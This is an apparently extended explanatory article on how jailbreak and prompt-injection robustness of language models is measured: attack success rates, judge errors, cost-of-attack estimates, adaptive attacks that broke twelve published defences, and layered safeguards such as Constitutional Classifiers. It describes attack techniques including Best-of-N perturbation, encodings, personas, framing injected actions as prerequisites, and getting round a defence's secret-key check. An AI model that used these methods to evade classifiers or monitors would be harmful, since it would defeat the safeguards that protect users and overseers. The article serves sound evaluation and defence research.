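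A low success rate per attempt can still mean many successful attacks. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, lists an attack success rate of 1.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, or 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 chats.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

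1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With p at 1%, the result is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A developer who reports 1% and an attacker who reports 63% may be describing the same model.

Real attempts rarely fit this formula, partly because some goals are much harder to reach than others. For example, three models might each comply on 1% of attempts overall. The first has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt at any goal, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal reaches 63% of them. The second has a 2% chance on half the goals and none on the rest, so the same attacker reaches 43%. The third always complies on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, so the attacker reaches 1% no matter how many attempts they make. If each goal has its own fixed rate, differences between goals can only lower the result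 below what the formula gives for the average rate.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern in real data. For any single jailbreak prompt, the chance of success approached 100% exponentially fast with repeated attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over many prompts approached 100% much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because a few prompts had tiny success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, and attributes one reported departure from it to the limited size of the datasets. The dispute affects whether results from a hundred attempts can be extrapolated to ten thousand, and until it is settled, running all ten thousand is safer.

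Attempts at the same goal can also depend on each other. A model set to always choose its most likely next token will give much the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a failed prompt gains little. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt will succeed more often than the formula suggests. Success will be less likely than the formula suggests if the attacker loses an account after the fifth try.

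### What a benchmark supplies

Benchmarks make rates comparable by fixing some or all of the goals, the attacks and the judge. HarmBench, released in 2024, was an early attempt to standardise all three. It has 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods, with results for 33 models and defences (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*). JailbreakBench followed in the same year with 100 behaviours in ten categories and a public store of jailbreak prompts, so other teams could rerun an attack instead of rebuilding it from a description.

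The choice of attacks matters, perhaps more than the choice of goals. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same models and attacks on both benchmarks and got nearly the same rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure. Hong and colleagues found that leaving out a single method could reverse which of two categories of attack looked stronger. Success also varied with the assistant model that wrote the attack prompts, a detail that papers can easily omit.

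MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that tests each model twice, first with plain requests and then under a fixed set of jailbreaks. The same judge scores both runs, and the drop in the safety score is the "resilience gap". In an early version, the gap averaged 19.8 percentage points across 39 text models. Including plain requests helps separate poor refusal training from weakness under attack, but the gap is a poor basis for ranking models. A model whose score falls from 95 to 75 has a larger gap than one whose score falls from 60 to 50, but it is still much safer under attack.

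In a more recent example, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals, so a model that refuses everything can't come top. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

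Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. These setups match what an attacker would face in each case, though the comparison may look unfair to the open models. The index mostly measures average behaviour. Only one of its five parts involves attacks, so a model with a single reliable jailbreak could score well.

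### How judges change the result

With hundreds of thousands of responses to read, the judge is nearly always another language model or a simple rule.

Niloy and Rahaman show how much measured robustness can depend on the scoring method. They put 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open-weight models and scored the same responses in two ways. A simple rule counted an attack as successful unless the response contained a stock refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. A language model, Phi-4, read the start of each response and labelled it harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table gives the attack success rates, with the strictest reading of Phi-4's labels in the last column.

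| Model | Simple rule | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the simple rule and the least vulnerable by the strictest standard. This is partly because the rule looked for refusals with straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often used curly ones, so at least 49 of its refusals were counted as successful attacks. The first two columns average 27% and 29% across the seven models, so checking the overall average would not have revealed the problem. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either judge against human labels, and Phi-4 judged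 its own responses in one row, so the table is better evidence about judges than about the seven models.

Automated judges more sophisticated than a list of phrases also often misclassify responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and found them on average only slightly better than guessing. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem, because on some behaviours nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

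The audit included only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the output in a typical test, so the headline result doesn't imply that automated judges get half of all verdicts wrong. The audit also doesn't measure how many successful attacks the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses that judge had marked as safe.

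The audit does establish that false alarms inflate the measured success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, makes random changes to the characters in a request, sends up to 10,000 versions and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. Each version gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 independent tries, even if the model never does anything harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N initially had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

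*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. It would also help to have people check a sample from every combination of model and attack, since a judge that works well on one combination may fail on another.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

A success rate within ten attempts treats all attempts as if they took equal computation, although one attack may fill in a template while another runs the target model more than a hundred times per step. Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their work factor, the amount of computation needed to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (a computer's additions and multiplications), a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 ×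 N × L operations, and computing gradients adds roughly twice that number.

The researchers give each attack up to ten steps per request and stop early if it succeeds. After each step, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far and the average computation it has used. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve, which rises steeply at the left if the model takes little computation to break and flattens out where more computation gains the attacker little. For example, when the researchers optimised attacks on a surrogate model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%.

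To compare curves, they read off the computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. They also calculate the area under the curve divided by the total computation, which captures how early the successes come. The three attacks are the same ones that the researchers ran on Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version:

- The template attack, JailBroken, picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random, such as a role-play or an encoding. Each step costs one response from the target and one verdict from the judge.
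- Each step of the rewriting attack, PAIR, also includes the cost of running the second language model.
- The gradient attack, GCG, tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step, which makes it by far the most expensive of the three.

The table shows the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The Tulu 3 rows show one model with 8 billion parameters at different stages of training. The Qwen2.5 rows show three sizes of a model trained in the same way.

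| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| + example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| + preferences between answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| + rewards for checkable answers | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
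| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

Tulu 3 was most robust after training on example answers, and the two later training stages undid part of the gain. By the end of training, the template attack worked on 90% of requests and took half the resources it had needed when the model was most robust. A developer who tested an intermediate version and released the final one would have greatly overestimated the released model's robustness.

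For Qwen2.5, growing from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made the gradient attack 20 times as expensive and the template attack less than three times as expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against the first kind of attack. That seems generous, because the larger model costs about 15 times as much to run in the first place. Once one allows for this, the gradient attack needed only about a third more work to reach 50% risk. (Its success rate after ten steps did fall, from 99% to 73%.)

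The amount of computation an attack needs also varies with the type of harm. On the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, the template attack needed the most computation to reach 50% risk for harassment, about five times as much as for cybercrime, which needed the least.

These models are small, and ten steps is very little for a gradient search, so "not reached" in the table doesn't mean unreachable. A language model judged the responses, but it hadn't been validated for this. Counting operations is a better measure of effort for an attacker who runs their own copy of a model than for a customer of a hosted service, who pays per token regardless of how much computation the provider uses.

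### The price of a universal jailbreak

For hosted models, FAR.AI's leaderboard measures cost in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested combinations of 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in a fictitious manual. The rest are additions such as a persona or a claim of authority, transformations such as encoding or translation, and scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

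The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Running all 1,500 on every goal would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight harmful goals in each of the five domains. If it worked on at least half of the goals in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones there. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72 goals for that domain. Combinations that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal jailbreaks.

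Three automated judges had to agree before a response counted as a success. One scored how far the response complied, one whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and one how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. The results were as follows:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
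|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The figures of $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as yielding harmful information in every domain tested. The technical results don't support that, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

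An attacker needs one working jailbreak and doesn't care about the average over 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight goals and drops it if fewer than four work. The attacker then runs the survivors on more goals, up to 103 in total, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is the product of four quantities:

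price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one passes × a correction for near-duplicates

The method includes this correction because ten variants of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. It puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at about $206, whereas dividing total spending by the number found gives $24. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, but the dollar figures changed a lot. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the labour of building it.

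When a search finds nothing, the expected number of combinations tried and the cost both become infinite. Timm and colleagues then calculate as if the pool had contained three universal jailbreaks, the largest expected number at which a search would still find none 5% of the time. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The bound reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't be used to tell whether one of these models is better defended than another.

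FAR.AI's leaderboard has a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have safeguards good enough that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is relative to the industry, since FAR.AI based it on defences that other developers already use. It also sets no limit on false positives. Claude Fable 5 blocked all the plain harmful requests before the model produced anything, but the test doesn't measure how many similar but harmless requests it would also have blocked.

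### What "none found" means

Suppose a share p of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. If the draws include none, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 0.3%. This is called the rule of three because the bound is close to three divided by the number of draws. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use for their counts, gives an upper limit of just under 0.4%.

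The pool contains more than 100 million combinations. If each were equally likely to be drawn, a share of 0.3% would mean that about 300,000 of them were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, and the result would still be unsurprising. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 draws without a success. The $14,200 is a bound on the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true share were 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

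The 500 expert combinations don't tighten the statistical bound, because one person chose them rather than sampling them at random. But on the two weaker models, the same combinations succeeded far more often than random ones, so their complete failure on the other two models is better evidence of robustness than another 500 random failures would have been.

Errors by the automated judges also affect the count. When FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the judges had marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would score only about 69%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% mark. The published counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low. The effect on the two stronger models is unknown because the sample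 included only earlier versions from the same developers, and after a second look the checkers found no successful attacks on those versions.

The bound applies only to the models FAR.AI tested in July 2026, with the safeguards they had that week, and to attacks drawn from the pool in the same way. The pool has no methods that search against the live target. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws set no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who uses such methods.

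## Why do defences fail once the attacker adapts to them?

A defence can block every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against one designed specifically for it. Researchers learned this over several years, as many defences for image classifiers were broken.

### How image defences kept breaking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted white-box attackers, who normally follow the gradient to find a change to a picture that fools the classifier. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting the gradient. For example, some added a processing step with no usable derivative, and others changed the picture at random before classifying it. The usual attack then got stuck, so these defences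 looked robust, although many altered pictures could still fool the classifier.

The workarounds were fairly simple. Where a step had no derivative, the researchers ran the real defence forwards but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly, under the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, held up, and still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack.

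After that, designers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, using only known tools. Many designers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The field therefore adopted a stricter rule, that someone who knows how the defence works has to build an attack specifically for it and has to be trying to break it.

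### Twelve defences and one loop

Research on language models largely dropped the habit of testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. According to Nasr and colleagues, designers tested new defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a stock search algorithm with little computation. In October 2025, they reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

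All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the way new candidates are produced. The four versions differ mainly in who or what does the proposing:

- The gradient version calculates which token swaps should bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.
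- The reinforcement learning version trains a language model to attack. This model reads the methods section of the defence's paper, tries a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. After many sessions (32 for each test case), training adjusts its weights to favour what scored well.
- The search version works like selective breeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. It can send up to 800 queries per scenario.
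- The human version was an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each submission.

### Results for each kind of defence

Three of the twelve defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. The search attack got past both more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious action as something the assistant had to finish before it could help the user, which explains why repeating the request helped little. RPO, which adds text optimised to make the model refuse jailbreaks, failed on 98% of HarmBench requests under the reinforcement learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack.

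Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data, and it failed in every case tested. For MetaSecAlign, a later model with the same purpose, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%.

Four defences are separate filters that look for injected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

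The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the outside text, and if the key is missing, it assumes the text has taken control. The attacking model learned to write text that let the detector repeat the key but still changed the assistant's task, and this worked every time. MELON uses a hidden dummy task, which did little to stop an attacker who knew about the defence.

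Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated email, chat and bookings, depend heavily on the model being defended. The table compares a fixed attack template with the search attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
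|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a designer who tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The headline attack success rate of "above 90%" doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe they could reach it with a larger budget, but they didn't test this. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

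### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, give a useful account of the mechanism. Most defences against injection look at some features φ(o) of an outside text o, such as its wording, its format or its effect on a test run. The defence blocks the text if those features fall in a region B that its designers have fitted to known attacks. The two quantities of interest are then quite different:

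Score on a fixed test = the share of known attacks o for which φ(o) is in B

Robustness = whether any text that achieves the attacker's goal has φ(o) outside B

A filter can catch every known attack and still fail badly against reworded ones. If it was trained on blunt commands, it may miss the same request written as a meeting note, because the note has the same purpose but different features. The attacker controls the text and can keep rewording it until the filter no longer detects it. Training on more examples of the same type fits the filter more closely to the known attacks and raises its score, but doesn't necessarily help it catch the rewordings.

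This also helps explain why adversarial training held up for images when many other defences failed. It generates new worst-case pictures against the current classifier at every step of training, so the classifier has no fixed list to fit. Nasr and colleagues note that the resulting robustness still covers only the kinds of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

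### Why human testers are still needed

For images, a simple program finds better attacks than any person could. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and a failed attempt gives no direct measure of progress. Attackers often use a substitute measure, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, but a prompt can score well on it without producing a harmful answer. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but revealed nothing about the defence. Rando and colleagues add that many successful jailbreaks use personas, long conversations or social pressure, which are difficult to optimise automatically.

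Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets many people against a single run of a program. Of the three individuals who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a developer who had relied on the program alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

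The human advantage has since narrowed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that beat deployed classifiers after they had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and asked them to write better ones. The best new algorithms succeeded 100% of the time against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning. The attacker needed the model's weights and only had to make the model print one particular word, so the result does not show that these algorithms could carry out a practical attack such as stealing someone's email.

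Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and *Claudini* only partly contradicts them. The agents developed their winning algorithms on unrelated models, so these were stronger general attacks, not ones designed around MetaSecAlign. But in a separate experiment, the agents worked directly against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI and raised the attack success rate from 48% to 80%, mostly by recombining existing ideas. *Claudini* proposes such agents as the minimum test for any new defence, which seems reasonable as long as people keep testing too.

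### What a convincing evaluation contains

Taken together, the work on images and text suggests that a test of a defence should meet these conditions:

- The attackers know the design and have the code.
- Somebody builds an attack for this particular defence, aimed at the component most likely to fail.
- Several kinds of attack run until their success stops rising, and the results show success at each budget.
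- Skilled people also try to break the defence, with easy access to it.
- The same attacks run against the undefended model, to show that they are any good.
- The judge works independently of the defence, and people check its verdicts.
- The results include the cost to ordinary users, in blocked requests and unfinished tasks.

The length of a test matters because an attacker can suddenly succeed after many failed attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attempts per round. None of the defences they tested leaked all the secrets within 25 rounds. In longer runs, five of them failed badly at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, usually after a long period with almost no leaks. A test that ended at round 200 would have missed the last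 two failures.

Athalye and colleagues suggest some checks for a weak attack. An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less, and an attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change the input more. The gradient attack on Qwen3-4B was weak by the first check, because rewriting the prompts succeeded far more often without using the weights.

The judge needs to be independent of the defence, because otherwise the defence can be built in a way that guarantees it passes. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence runs the evaluator's own judge and withholds every answer the judge would mark as harmful. The measured attack success rate would be zero, however many harmful answers the judge misses.

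Even then, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Does the result depend on an unrealistic attacker?

The main objection to this standard is that real attackers don't have unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break them.

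Their own data are a better answer to the objection. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed few queries. The median, which excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded, ranged from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence, and was 14 for Gemini with Spotlighting. Full knowledge wasn't essential either. The search usually beat MELON without it, and the contestants broke every challenge without knowing which defences they might be facing.

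A more serious limitation is that the search attack could see how the assistant responded to each attempt and, when attacking filters, the filter's confidence score. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually sees neither. If the defence is public or on sale, they could practise on their own copy of the assistant, but the twelve success rates don't measure how often the finished text would work on someone else's assistant.

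A defence's value also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one contest challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini, which would matter to an attacker with only a few tries. For GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON. These figures are weak evidence either way, because the contest tested each defence on only one pair of user task and attack task, and contestants varied greatly in skill.

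Even with all of these limits, the conclusion holds that a near-zero score on a fixed test doesn't establish robustness. The stronger claim that some of the defences offer "essentially no protection" holds for an attacker who can make dozens of attempts and see the results, but it is unproven for one who gets only one blind attempt.

### Retests and newer defences

Other teams have retested some of the twelve. Hand-written injections almost never worked on StruQ, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that a standard gradient attack succeeded about 60% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tried the same kind of attack on more varied tasks and measured success scores above 0.80 out of 1. Adapting the attack weakened the defence further. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that broke Circuit Breakers 100% of the time after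 making three changes to an attack used in that defence's original evaluation.

He and colleagues found a smaller effect when they retested seven defences on Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. The rates may be so far below those of Nasr and colleagues because small models are less able to carry out an injected task.

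The same paper introduces RETA, a defence reported to withstand adaptive attacks. It trains the assistant to check at each step whether its next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether the outside text looks suspicious. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded both for succeeding and for using strategies unlike its earlier ones. With RETA, six adaptive attacks, including the search method of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 3.8% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

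This result is promising, and it comes from a much better test than most of the twelve defences originally had. But the worst single rate, 7.5%, is three successes in 40 cases, so the true rate could be nearly 20%. All six attacks came from earlier papers, and reusing earlier attacks misled the designers of image defences. Outsiders still need to test RETA with an attack they build around its reasoning step.

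Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI testing tools, claim that one defence withstood all 15,000 attacks. It was a simple filter that blocked any answer containing text copied from the chatbot's instructions. However, their scoring program also looked for copied text, so if the chatbot had given away a password spelled backwards, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. The result therefore shows mainly that the filter and the scoring program detect the same thing. More interestingly, a combination of the other defences leaked no secrets in 5,000 attacks, although most of them had failed individually.

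Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a defence in which rules outside the model decide which actions the assistant may take, whatever the injected text has led it to attempt. On a small open-weight model, Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, meant to trick the model that writes the rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one and used a single hand-written template with no search. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the assistant completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

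## How much harder have deployed safeguards made attacks?

Most defences that researchers have broken in published tests were single measures. The leading hosted models now combine several safeguards, and an attack has to get past all of them. For the most heavily defended subjects, these safeguards have raised the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak from minutes to hours. The best attackers still get through, and the safeguards also block many harmless requests.

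### How a layered system handles a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical, and disguises the question to make it look harmless. A system with a full set of layers would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. An input classifier scores the prompt for harmfulness and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold.
2. If the prompt gets through, the model's refusal training may still lead it to decline.
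3. If the model starts to answer, a probe scores its internal activity. A probe is a very simple classifier whose input is the numbers that the model computes while processing each token.
4. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway through.
5. Later, automated systems search for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The provider can then restrict the account and retrain the classifiers on the attack.

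The details vary between products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes refusal training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, real-time scans of certain conversations and a later search across conversations. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses an answer when the internal activity looks suspicious, and a separate check decides whether to block it. Two more models check the text. A fast one picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one judges whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. With Claude Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user may still get an answer.

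OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so barriers along the chain can prevent it even if an attacker gets past one of them. The extra barriers help less if the same technique works on several of them.

### When layers multiply the difficulty

The chance that an attack gets past three layers A, B and C is

P(past A) × P(past B, given past A) × P(past C, given past A and B)

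If the layers fail independently, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks then miss only 0.1% together. But if all three miss the same 10%, the system misses 10% too, no better than a single layer.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of the attacks in a test use a disguise that gets past every layer. The system will miss at least 5% of the test attacks, however many layers of this kind it has. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time.

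If the request and the answer are both in a code that the model understands but the classifiers don't, the input and output classifiers may both fail. A third classifier of the same type would probably not help much. A layer that uses different information, such as the model's internal activity or the account's history, is more likely to catch what the others miss.

### Constitutional Classifiers

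Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its layers of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained from a "constitution", a written set of rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals.

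A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers covering every category in the constitution. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these with known jailbreak techniques, and prompt a model to invent new attacks. They train the classifiers on all this text, together with harmless requests that help limit false positives. When a new threat appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

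To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

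The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues give some reason to focus on complete success. They model a dangerous project as a series of steps and assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

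That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the test only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker might also find a missing answer in a textbook, so Willison's objection is still reasonable.

Sharma and colleagues reran a random sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place:

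| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training made little difference. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three in four of the rest. One would also need the output classifier's success rate when used alone to tell whether the two classifiers fail independently.

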